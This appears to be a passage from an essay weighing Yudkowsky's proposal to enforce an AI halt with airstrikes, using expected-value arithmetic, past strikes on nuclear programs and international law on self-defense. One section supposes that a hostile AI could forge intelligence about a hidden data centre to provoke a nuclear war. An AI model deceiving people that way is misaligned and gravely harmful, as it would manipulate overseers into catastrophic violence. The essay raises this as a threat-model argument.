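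A supporter can reply that the strike protects the halt as a whole, because if one country completes a forbidden training run unpunished, others will follow. That seems right, but it changes the meaning of s, which becomes the chance that bombing one building deters every other country for as long as the halt has to last. An estimate that takes p from the whole future of AI should not take s from the success of a single bombing raid.

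The formula also compares a strike only with doing nothing, and there are usually other options. In 2023 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that a world worried enough about AI to risk nuclear war could also spend trillions of dollars on making AI safe, and could cut off a holdout's trade, chips and internet access. The critic thought that p would be much lower in that world than it is now. Suppose that cyber sabotage had a 30 percent chance of averting the danger and a 2 percent chance of causing nuclear war, while an airstrike had a 50 percent chance of averting it and a 10 percent chance of causing nuclear war. With p at 0.1 and w at 0.6, choosing the airstrike over sabotage would add 0.02 to the expected benefit and 0.048 to the expected harm, so sabotage would be better. With p at 0.95, the airstrike would add 0.19 to the benefit and the same 0.048 to the harm, so it would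 be better. Proponents of a halt would answer that sanctions may be too slow and that safety research does not help if the holdout ignores it.

The same critic thought q would be high and s low against a nuclear power. The critic imagined China giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley, and put the chance that the Americans would comply at less than 1 percent. In this scenario, the Americans would suspect a bluff, fear further ultimatums, speed up their AI work and move their data centers somewhere safer. China would then have to back down or start a war. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, many countries would make the threat together and in advance, but the critic replied that a nuclear power outside the treaty would face much the same ultimatum. The chance of nuclear war is far lower if the target has neither nuclear weapons nor an ally that does,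 but that case raises a different moral problem.

### Acting on an outlier's confidence

The critic thought the proposal might make sense for someone nearly certain of doom, and did not condemn Yudkowsky for it, but objected that most people, even on that forum, were not that certain. If one of a government's twenty advisers put p at 95 percent and the rest put it at 5 percent, the average would be 9.5 percent, close to the uncertain cases in the table. The lone adviser might be right, but the government would need a reason to think so besides the adviser's confidence.

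Another danger is that if each country acts on its own estimate of the risk, the most frightened government with bombers would decide for all of them, and that government is more likely than the others to have overestimated the risk. Respected scientists also fear technologies other than AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a 2024 call by leading biologists to stop work toward "mirror bacteria," synthetic organisms that might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If a sincere belief in an extinction risk were enough to justify bombing, a government that was sure mirror bacteria posed such a risk would be justified in bombing a foreign biology laboratory.

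Yudkowsky's coalition partly answers this objection, because several great powers would have to be convinced before anyone attacked. This safeguard would be much stronger if some of them had wanted to build the technology themselves. But states can agree for bad reasons, such as a wish to keep a rival poor, and allies that share intelligence may all be misled by the same errors.

### A strike that only delays

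Destroying chips does not destroy the knowledge of how to use them. Bombing sets a program back by a length of time that varies from case to case, and the delay counts toward s only if something removes the danger in the meantime. Yudkowsky estimated in TIME that making superhuman AI safe could take 30 years. If each strike delayed the program by two years, the coalition would need 15 strikes to cover that period. If each strike carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear war, the chance of at least one such war would be 79 percent.

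Even that might be worth it for someone who put p at 0.95 and expected the campaign to succeed, since 0.95 is about twice 0.79 × 0.6, but it clearly wouldn't be for someone who put p at 0.1. The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because a country that had lost two or three data centers might give up, its government might fall, or the delay might be long enough to persuade it. It could also be too optimistic, because a country might build its next data center under a mountain.

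Delaying extinction has some value even if it can't be prevented. Two more years of life for 8 billion people would be an enormous good, perhaps a twentieth of all the years they would otherwise have lived. On Parfit's view, the delay is worth almost nothing, because two years are so few compared with a possible future of a billion years. The case for strikes therefore depends more on the delay helping to prevent extinction for people who care about the distant future than for people who care mainly about the living.

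### A poor country that wants AI for medicine

The critic on the forum imagined Uganda building an AI to cure a disease that plagued the country. Foreigners whose treaty Uganda had never signed would order it to stop and bomb it if it refused. The critic thought this would be wrong even if the foreigners tried to compensate Uganda in other ways.

The formula would not protect Uganda from a strike. A strike that killed 500 people would cause a direct loss of 500 divided by 8 billion, or about 6 in 100 million on a scale where extinction is 1. If there were no risk of nuclear war and the strike were 90 percent effective, it would be justified even if p, the chance that the data center would cause extinction, were only one in ten million. Almost any large computer in a weak country would be a legitimate target, while a much more dangerous one in Russia might be safe because Russia could retaliate.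 Few people would accept that, which is a good reason to think expected loss cannot be the only test.

Supporters have a partial answer. If negotiators kept the exemption Yudkowsky considered for biology-only AI, it might cover Uganda's project. A coalition could also give Uganda the drugs, or inspected access to existing AI, before threatening anyone. This would be fair to Uganda if the coalition kept its promises, but poor countries have often had to wait for medicines that rich ones already had. If Uganda really were about to build a superintelligence, its good intentions would not protect anyone. But a medical model is very unlikely to become one, so the coalition would owe Uganda strong evidence and a chance to respond.

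### Killing bystanders

Many people believe that some acts are wrong even if they save more lives than they take. A surgeon, for example, may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with that patient's organs. A strike would kill engineers, guards and cleaners, and a nuclear war would kill billions of people in countries that had nothing to do with the dispute, many of them by hunger.

One reply is that the coalition would target the machines and would not want anyone to die, whereas the surgeon needs the patient to die. That may excuse some of the deaths at the data center, particularly if the coalition warned the staff to leave. It is a weaker excuse for a famine that the coalition foresaw and chose to risk. Another reply is that such limits give way when the stakes are high enough. Many people who would never kill one person to save five would kill one to save a million. But in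 that example the million are certain to die otherwise, while the danger from AI is disputed.

A better test is whether the bystanders would have reason to accept the risk for their own sake. Kenya has not consented to the risk of a nuclear winter or to the risk from a Russian AI. If p were 0.95, with the other numbers from the first case, a farmer there would have a 95 percent chance of dying without the strike and about a 54 percent chance with it, so the coalition could truthfully say it was acting for the farmer's benefit too. It could not truthfully say so with the numbers from the second case, because the strike would raise the farmer's chance of dying from 10 percent to about 19 percent.

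### A hostile AI that wants a war

The critic's last argument was that an AI that already wanted to get rid of humanity might welcome a nuclear war if it could survive somewhere. A treaty that sent bombers after secret data centers would give it an easy way to start one. The AI could provoke the coalition into attacking Russia by forging evidence of a hidden cluster there, without building anything. Bad intelligence about weapons of mass destruction similarly helped bring about the invasion of Iraq.

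An AI that depended on human power plants and chip factories would have a strong reason to avoid a nuclear war, at least until it could run them itself. If it no longer depended on them, the halt would already have come too late. The worry about forged evidence is more serious, and it applies equally to forgeries by people. If only one alarm in four were real, a p of 0.95 would fall to about 0.24. In the first case, the expected benefit of a strike would still exceed the expected harm, but the ratio would fall from 8:1 to 2:1. On-site inspectors could catch many false alarms, but the coalition would be most likely to consider bombing a country that had refused to admit them.

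### Making a threat and carrying it out

A coalition can be right to threaten a strike that it would be wrong to carry out. In the second case, the strike would raise the expected loss from 0.10 to 0.19. But if announcing it in advance had more than about a 47 percent chance of stopping the project before it began, a threat the coalition was committed to carrying out would lower the expected loss, even though the strike would still be a mistake if the threat failed. If threats worked only 1 percent of the time, as the forum critic expected of a Chinese ultimatum to the United States, the coalition would do better not to make one.

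Bluffing would be better still if it worked equally well. Parfit thought that when others cannot read our intentions, it would be "morally better merely to appear" to be people who carry out their threats, and he considered nuclear deterrence the clearest example. A single leader might manage this, but a coalition would find it much harder, because several governments would have to publish the policy, train the crews and choose the targets while secretly agreeing never to attack. A single leak would end the bluff. Yudkowsky did not propose a bluff, and he saw little moral difference between making such a threat and carrying it out.

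Parfit's remark was also conditional. He suggested that we should perhaps become people who carry out their threats if others have "sufficiently bad intentions." An aggressor planning an invasion fits that condition, but a government that sincerely believes its AI is safe and wants it to cure diseases does not.

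## Airstrikes on nuclear programs, and strikes that were called off

No government has bombed a data center to stop a training run, so both sides of the debate cite past attacks on nuclear programs. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen such attacks since 1941 against countries that had no nuclear weapons. The first target was a plant in German-occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. British commandos failed to destroy it in 1942. Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it in November 1943 but set production back by only a few months. In 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying heavy water and equipment to Germany.

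A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which takes long rows of centrifuges or similar machines to produce. An attacker has to know which material a country is trying to make and where.

### Osirak, 1981

France sold Iraq the Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, for peaceful purposes only. It was under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, but Israel saw it as the start of a weapons program. In 1977 Israel proposed joint strikes to Iran, which declined. Days after Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, Iranian jets hit the reactor but did little damage. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed it before it had begun operating, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced "three, four,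 five bombs."

Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not strike back. Libya wanted to bomb Israel's Dimona reactor in revenge and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union to help, but Fuhrmann notes that neither showed much interest. Iraq's main response was a covert weapons program. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) found that the attack triggered this program, where none had existed before, and also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The program was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

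Scholars disagree about which of these effects mattered more. Defenders of the raid can point out that Iraq never got any plutonium from Osirak, that France at first offered to rebuild the reactor but never did, and that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Critics doubt that the reactor would have produced a bomb. According to *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, a National Interest commentary on Braut-Hegghammer's research, Iraq's program was drifting before 1981, its political momentum toward weapons was "inconsistent at best," and the reactor was poorly designed for the purpose. If Iraq had illegally made plutonium there, it would probably have lost its fuel supply.

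The critics seem to have the stronger case. The raid removed one way of making a bomb, but if Saddam had no weapons program at the time, it probably did not delay a bomb by much. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped Iraq from building one, and nobody could have counted on them in 1981. Even in that war, bombing had limits. American aircraft attacked many Iraqi nuclear sites, but many bombs missed, and some facilities survived because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. UN inspectors later found and dismantled much of what the bombers had left.

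### Syria, 2007

Syria's reactor at al Kibar was a clearer case because North Korea was helping to build it, Syria had kept it secret, and it was not yet running. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush was sure the US Air Force could do it, but he refused because he thought bombing a sovereign country "with no warning or announced justification would create severe blowback." Israel carried out the strike itself in September 2007.

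Syria did not retaliate for the strike, and few foreign leaders condemned Israel. Syria denied that it had been building a reactor and bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. There is no sign that it ever started on a replacement.

Secrecy helped both sides. Israel did not officially admit the attack for more than ten years, so Syria's president could ignore it without looking weak. Yudkowsky's coalition could not keep its role in a strike secret, because it would have threatened the strike openly, and a government that defied the threat and lost its data center would be humiliated in public.

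### Stuxnet

Security researchers discovered the computer worm Stuxnet in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It reached the control systems of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while operators saw normal readings. Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. The worm killed nobody and did not start a war, and for months Iranian engineers could not tell whether the cause was sabotage or bad parts.

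It also achieved less than a successful bombing would have. Iran installed new machines and was soon producing enriched uranium faster than before. The worm also spread to tens of thousands of computers outside Iran, and once researchers published how it worked, Iran could defend against it. Sabotage like this would suit a coalition that wanted a few months for diplomacy, but it could hardly sustain a halt for decades.

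### Iran in 2025 and 2026

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent that weapons need. On June 13 Israel began bombing nuclear sites and killing scientists and military commanders. On June 22 American bombers dropped fourteen of their heaviest bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Natanz and at Fordow, which lies under a mountain, and a submarine fired missiles at a nuclear complex in Isfahan. Iran launched hundreds of missiles at Israel. It also attacked an American air base in Qatar after giving advance warning, and a ceasefire followed within a day.

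President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's program. American intelligence initially estimated that they had delayed it by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. On February 28, 2026, eight months after the first strikes, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Trump said a major reason was to prevent Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The United States and Israel bombed nuclear sites a second time, and Iran's retaliation included attacks on Amazon data centers.

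The physical damage has already lasted longer than the early assessment suggested. According to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026), the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged facilities in the sixteen months since June 2025.

But outsiders now know much less about the program than they did before June 2025, when inspectors visited the declared sites and measured the uranium. Ynet's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report from June 2026, saying the agency had no information on the stockpile and was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities." A month later, Grossi said the agency believed the uranium was still at the nuclear sites, though it could not check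 this, according to Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026). Iran says nobody may inspect the damaged sites until there is an approved procedure for doing so in wartime conditions, as Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) reports.

The strikes destroyed buildings and machines, but the most dangerous material may have survived. Iran may be leaving the ruins alone because it expects repairs to attract more bombs. If so, the delay will last only as long as its enemies are willing to keep attacking. Satellites can show that nobody is rebuilding Fordow, but they are much less likely to reveal a small enrichment plant in a tunnel that no inspector has visited. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief on earlier strikes, warned of this combination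 of a temporary stop, a program that moves underground, and a false sense of security.

### Patterns across the cases

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which one country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tested which features of the two countries made an attack more likely. A history of violent conflict between the two had a large effect (estimate 2.845, standard error 1.006) that is unlikely to be due to chance. A later team got the same estimate using the original data and code, which confirms the calculation. But attacks on nuclear programs are so rare that a few cases can still strongly affect the result.

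More surprisingly, they found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor that of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that governments accept severe consequences if they think the other country might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive. This is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's own account of China and North Korea, where he says the United States held back partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe. Perhaps fear leads governments to plan an attack, and the likely consequences then determine whether they carry it out.

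The type of government also mattered. Every country without nuclear weapons whose nuclear sites were attacked was undemocratic, although several democracies, including Australia, Britain, France and India, considered building a bomb or built one. Fuhrmann considers it unthinkable that the United States would have bombed British facilities in the 1950s. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

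Governments bomb the nuclear programs of their enemies and tolerate those of their friends. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence would be equally deadly whoever built it, so a coalition enforcing his halt would have to be as ready to bomb a friendly democracy as a hostile dictatorship. Nothing in the nuclear record suggests that governments would behave this way.

The sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 had mixed results. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's program modestly. Wartime attacks achieved less, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came well before the target was close to a weapon, when an attacker's legal justification is weakest.

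### China, 1963–64

None of the countries above had nuclear weapons when its program came under attack. Fuhrmann's survey includes only one strike aimed at the nuclear facilities of a country that did have them. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the Gulf War, but they landed far from it. Yudkowsky's example was a strike on Russia, and the closest precedents are attacks that governments considered but did not carry out.

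President John F. Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable." An official later recalled him musing about sending "an anonymous airplane" to take out the Chinese facilities. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that his administration seriously considered an attack. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, listed options from propaganda and blockade to commando raids from Taiwan, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. In their covering memo, they nevertheless called open force "unrealistic." They warned that China might retaliate, and that even if force made it sign a ban on nuclear tests, it might not keep its word. They thought Soviet help could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender.

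Kennedy tried to get that help. In July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman raised the subject in Moscow, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested and predicted that a bomb would make China "more restrained." Kennedy also discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. He asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as the reactor site at Baotou without being shot down.

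Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, wrote the most careful analysis in April 1964. He saw advantages in a strike, since it would give India and Japan less reason to build their own bombs. But the United States might not have found all the targets, and an attack would delay China's nuclear program by perhaps four or five years. China would probably then rebuild underground with better air defenses, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. Johnson had also concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, so he did not think the threat justified the risk.

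Two of Johnson's points bear directly on the plan for AI. He thought that other countries might accept a strike if China were openly flouting worldwide arms control agreements. Proponents of an AI halt want to set up roughly that situation, but Johnson expected China to test a bomb before anyone could negotiate such agreements. When a colleague suggested that the secretary of state might hint at preventive action in a speech, Johnson objected that a warning would help China foil the attack, stir up fears of war, and give China a justification for its program. Yudkowsky wants the warning because it might make the attack unnecessary, but a warning does little good against a country that will build the bomb regardless, as Johnson assumed China would.

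On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's top advisers decided that they would rather let China test a nuclear weapon than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action," and he agreed. They were still open to acting with the Soviets, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador made clear that his government took a Chinese bomb for granted. Johnson was also campaigning as the candidate of peace, and he did not want a war with China.

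China tested its bomb on October 16, and the debris showed that it contained enriched uranium. The Americans had assumed that China would use plutonium, and had been watching the suspected reactor at Baotou. Robert Johnson had described the enrichment plant at Lanzhou as "incomplete and possibly incompleteable," but it had produced its first satisfactory material that January. A raid on Baotou alone would have risked a war and left the Lanzhou plant intact.

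Burr and Richelson think an attack on China's nuclear program would "undoubtedly have done far more harm than good," largely because China behaved cautiously once it had the bomb. That reasoning may not apply to AI. Someone who fears superintelligence would answer that a government's caution offers no protection if it cannot control what it has built.

### The Soviet threats of 1969

Five years later, the Soviet Union talked of attacking China, which by then had a small nuclear arsenal. In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Gerson (2010) argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that Mao meant the ambush to deter Soviet aggression. Soviet leaders saw it only as aggression, and they apparently retaliated two weeks later with much heavier weapons.

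The Soviets used nuclear threats to press China for talks about the border. Their radio broadcasts in Mandarin described rockets of practically unlimited range, but China ignored them. In June Soviet bombers moved east and practiced strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. In August a KGB officer, Boris Davydov, asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed those facilities. Burr (2001) published the record of that conversation and documents the American disagreement over it. The State Department put the chance of an attack at less than even and called the question a curiosity. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly."

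China took the threat seriously only after August 27, when the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out foreign governments. It agreed to talks a few weeks later, which Gerson calls a rare success for nuclear threats. But the threat almost backfired when Mao and other leaders became convinced that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. They left Beijing in mid-October, and on October 18 China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so.

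Nobody outside Moscow knows whether the Soviets ever intended to strike, so there may have been no strike to call off. They had good reasons not to attack. American analysts pointed out that bombing could not permanently remove the Chinese threat, and that both sides wanted to avoid a full-scale war. Premier Zhou Enlai had told a Pakistani visitor that China would answer an attack with a war that would "know no boundaries." China also agreed to the talks Moscow had asked for, which was a small concession. A coalition enforcing a halt would demand a much larger one, because the other government would have to give up a project it might consider vital to its future.

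### North Korea, 1994

The crisis with North Korea began when IAEA inspectors found irregularities at its nuclear plants and asked for special inspections, and North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States considered bombing the nuclear complex at Yongbyon. William Perry, the secretary of defense, later said the Americans "were prepared to risk a war to stop it." The United States held back because of the damage that war would probably have done, since much of Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery.

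A deal made the strike unnecessary. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze held for about eight years, longer than Robert Johnson had expected a bombing campaign to delay China's nuclear program. But North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium, the deal collapsed, and the country tested a bomb in 2006. An eight-year delay without a war compares well with anything airstrikes have achieved, but proponents of a halt would say that an AI deal that ended the same way would be fatal.

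### What carries over to data centers

The number of targets matters for data centers as it did for reactors. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main site, so one raid was enough. The same would be true of a small country with a single large AI campus. The campus would be easier to find and hit than Fordow because it stands above ground and needs rows of cooling equipment, and it contains no nuclear material that could contaminate the area. The United States and China have many large sites. A government that expected an attack could also disperse its chips or put them underground, though it would still have to get rid of the heat.

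A data center could be rebuilt much faster than a nuclear facility. Some of the largest went up in under two years, while Johnson estimated that China would need four or five years to rebuild. The chips are the hard part to replace. Iraq never got Osirak back because France did not sell it another reactor, and a coalition that controlled the supply of AI chips could likewise refuse to sell them to a country whose data center it had bombed. If the country could still buy chips or make its own, the strike would achieve little. It might not even need new chips, because its government could take over those in commercial data centers, which can also train models, and resume the work. A centrifuge plant is harder to replace this way because few civilian facilities use the same equipment.

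The largest difference between bombing a nuclear program and bombing a data center is in what survives. Uranium is heavy, and Iran's may lie under rubble. The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* estimates that retrieving and disposing of it would take weeks if not months, with special machines and protective suits. A trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, fit in a file that a developer can copy to another country before a strike. Developers also save copies during a training run in case the hardware fails. Suppose bombs destroy a site and its chips on day 60 of a 100-day run. If a recent copy exists elsewhere, almost none of the work is lost, and a second site of the same size could finish the run in 40 days, or one a quarter of the size in 160.

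A coalition would therefore have to strike early, preferably before the run began, as Israel did with both reactors, but that is when it would know least about the site's purpose. American intelligence watched China's program for years and still got the fuel wrong, and the purpose of a data center is even harder to determine. If the coalition guessed wrong, the strike might backfire as the Osirak raid did, and make a government with no particular interest in superintelligence determined to build it in secret. Iraq needed ten years to get close to a bomb after that raid. A government that still had chips and a copy of its best model could move much faster, and it would have little reason to let inspectors in after the strike.

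## Whether international law would permit a strike

Suppose a coalition led by the United States and China bombs a training site in a country that never joined the halt. The country has no nuclear weapons and has neither attacked nor threatened anyone. Its government says the AI is for medicine and industry, and it has turned inspectors away because it never agreed to admit them. The coalition's experts think the training run will finish in 40 days and produce a superintelligence.

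Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which binds nearly every state, prohibits "the threat or use of force" against any other state. *Attacking Big Data*, by the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen for the Lieber Institute, lists three exceptions: consent by the state concerned, authorization by the UN Security Council, and self-defense against an actual or imminent armed attack. Saying that it wanted only to destroy chips would not help the coalition. Israel wanted no Iraqi territory when it bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council still found that the raid violated the Charter.

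The UN Charter's ban on the use of force also covers threats. In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, advised that a threat of force is unlawful if the force itself would be. If the strike would be illegal, so would the warning that Yudkowsky wants, even if it worked and no strike followed.

### Self-defense against something that is not yet an attack

Article 51 of the Charter preserves the "inherent right" of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." In the example, nobody has attacked the coalition. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) explains that, under the ICJ's 2003 judgment on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, a state claiming self-defense must identify specific attacks and show how the target is connected to them. The coalition could point only to a future attack by a machine that does not exist yet.

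Lawyers disagree about how early a state may act. Marko Milanovic, a law professor at the University of Reading, described three positions in Middle East Eye's *Are the US–Israeli strikes on Iran justified under international law?* (2026). On the strict reading, which many states in the Global South prefer, a state may respond only once an attack has begun. Others allow anticipatory self-defense against an imminent attack. Some of them take "imminent" to mean about to happen, while others ask whether the attacker has the intent and means to attack and whether this is the last chance to stop it. The most permissive position allows preventive self-defense, which Milanovic says virtually all states and legal experts reject. The coalition therefore has to show that the threat was imminent, and even then it would persuade only some states.

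The usual test of imminence comes from an incident in 1837. British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." A coalition that had watched the site for months and debated what to do would find it hard to satisfy a literal reading of Webster's test.

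Some lawyers think Webster's words have misled people. Oakley (2020), in *Through the Looking Glass*, argues that the main test is whether force is necessary, and that imminence is only one factor. On that view, the coalition could argue that only a strike would stop the run, and it would matter less whether the disaster was days or months away. But it would have to show that the alternatives had failed or were too slow. Corn and Jensen believe that many kinds of cyber sabotage, such as corrupting an AI's training data, would not amount to force, although they might still be unlawful if they coerced the other state in its own affairs. If the coalition could ruin the run through such sabotage, it would struggle to prove that a strike was necessary.

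Others would loosen the test of imminence for the gravest threats. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the George W. Bush administration claimed a right of "preemption" against catastrophic dangers that were still emerging, a doctrine the Council on Foreign Relations calls controversial. Despite the name, this was preventive force. Bethlehem (2012), a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, made a more careful proposal in *Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State’s Right of Self-Defense*. Governments would consider how immediate and how probable an attack is, whether it belongs to a pattern of continuing armed activity, how much harm it would do, and whether they are likely to get another chance to stop it with less harm to others. They would not need to know exactly where or how the attack would come, provided they had a reasonable and objective basis for expecting it.

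The scale of the harm clearly supports the coalition's case, and so does the lack of a later chance to act if a finished superintelligence would be unstoppable. But the host country has no record of armed activity, and experts disagree widely about how likely that harm is. Bethlehem was also writing about armed groups such as Al Qaeda, whose intentions were not in doubt.

The US government made a similar argument in April 2026, when it defended its war against Iran. In a footnote to the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), its legal adviser argued that a state need not wait until a hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch. Defense may be futile by then, so the last effective opportunity comes before the government has the weapon. Yudkowsky's reasoning about superintelligence is close to this, and *Article XII* of the draft treaty in If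 Anyone Builds It invokes Article 51 on similar grounds. But the footnote concerned "a self-avowedly hostile actor," and the State Department ultimately relied on the claim that the United States and Israel had been in an armed conflict with Iran for years, rather than on imminence. The coalition in the example has no earlier conflict to cite.

The coalition's claim is weakest on intent. The government in the example believes its AI is safe, so the situation is more like a badly built dam above a neighbor's town than an army massing at the border. Corn and Jensen considered whether the United States could treat China's AI development as an imminent armed attack and thought this "extremely unlikely." They were writing about great-power competition rather than extinction, but a greater danger does not show that the government intends to attack.

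In international law, the plea of necessity can apply even to dangers that nobody intends. It can excuse a state for breaking an obligation if the state had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The UN's International Law Commission has illustrated the plea with the case of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that ran aground in international waters off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast, and no state protested. But the commission does not allow the plea for breaches of peremptory norms, the few rules from which states cannot exempt themselves. Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that the ban on force is widely accepted as such a norm. He concludes that a new exception would need the support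 of at least an overwhelming majority of states. The cases also differ because the *Torrey Canyon* was an abandoned wreck at sea, while the data center is in a sovereign country and has people working inside it.

### How states reacted to earlier strikes

Customary international law can change when states act in a new way and believe the law permits or requires it, a belief called *opinio juris*. If governments had generally accepted strikes on nuclear programs as lawful, the coalition could argue by analogy that a strike on a data center would be lawful too.

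Yudkowsky cited Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent, but the Security Council's response makes it a bad one. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) "strongly condemns" the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter, says Iraq is entitled to redress, and calls on Israel not to repeat or threaten such attacks. The Council's voting record shows that all fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favor. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) quotes the American view that "the military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" does not by itself justify force.

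The Council also noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, while Israel had not joined. A coalition might win some sympathy by pointing out that its target had refused inspectors, but Article 2(4) protects states whether or not they admit inspectors. The host government could also quote the resolution in its defense, because the Council recognized the "inalienable sovereign right" of all states, especially developing ones, to build up technology for peaceful purposes. However, the Council imposed no sanctions, so the condemnation had little consequence for Israel.

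The near silence after Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007 looks like a more promising precedent for the coalition. Lawfare treats the strike as evidence in the debate over pre-emptive self-defense against nuclear threats, though not enough to settle it. Opinio Juris' *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (2018) discounts even that, with good reason, because silence counts as acceptance only when the circumstances call for a response, and Israel had neither admitted the strike nor offered a legal justification. A coalition that struck openly and invoked Article 51 would force governments to take a position, so their silence would be stronger evidence of acceptance but also less likely.

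Israel justified its June 2025 strikes on Iran by telling the Security Council that it faced imminent Iranian attacks and had reached "the last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. The United States said its own strikes were in collective self-defense of Israel. Galbraith (2025), in *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, points out that this claim depends on whether Israel was itself acting lawfully.

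Israel had a stronger factual case than the coalition in the example would have. Iran had fired missiles at Israel in 2024, and the day before Israel's first strikes the IAEA had found Iran in breach of its obligations. But American intelligence had concluded earlier in the year that Iran had not decided to build a weapon and was at least a year from being able to put one on a ballistic missile. According to Galbraith, only Israel clearly supported the American strikes at the Council's emergency meeting on June 22, while China, Russia, Algeria, Iraq, Pakistan and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that they were legal. Several Western governments had been more supportive of Israel's first attacks, and Just Security counts France and Germany among those that reaffirmed its right to self-defense. Gill thought the strikes were closer to preventive war than to any current reading of self-defense.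 As a leader of the coalition, China would have to defend a kind of strike whose legality it had questioned.

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, lawyers and governments moved further apart. More than 100 experts in the United States signed a letter, publicized in Georgetown Law's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026), that called the start of the campaign "a clear violation of the United Nations Charter" (quoted in Common Dreams 2026). Several governments were more lenient. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) reports that the leaders of Canada and Australia supported the United States in acting to prevent an Iranian bomb, while Britain, France and Germany said only that they did not take part. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying the events under international law would "have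 relatively little effect." Spain rejected the operation. Norway said it did not meet the legal threshold for a pre-emptive attack, according to Shafaq News' *World powers split over US-Israel strikes, Iran retaliation*.

Less than two weeks after the war began, the Security Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Russia abstaining, to condemn Iran's attacks on its neighbors (UN, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The Council could not have condemned the American strikes, because the United States has a veto.

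These reactions do not amount to a new rule. Canada and Australia endorsed the aim of stopping an Iranian bomb, but neither said in its statement that the law allows preventive strikes. The United States did not claim such a right either when it defended the war. If even the states that carry out these attacks describe them as ordinary self-defense, it is hard to argue that they believe in a wider right. The record does suggest that powerful states can break the rule against an unpopular government with few consequences. A country that had attacked nobody and said it was trying to cure diseases would have more support from other states than Iran did.

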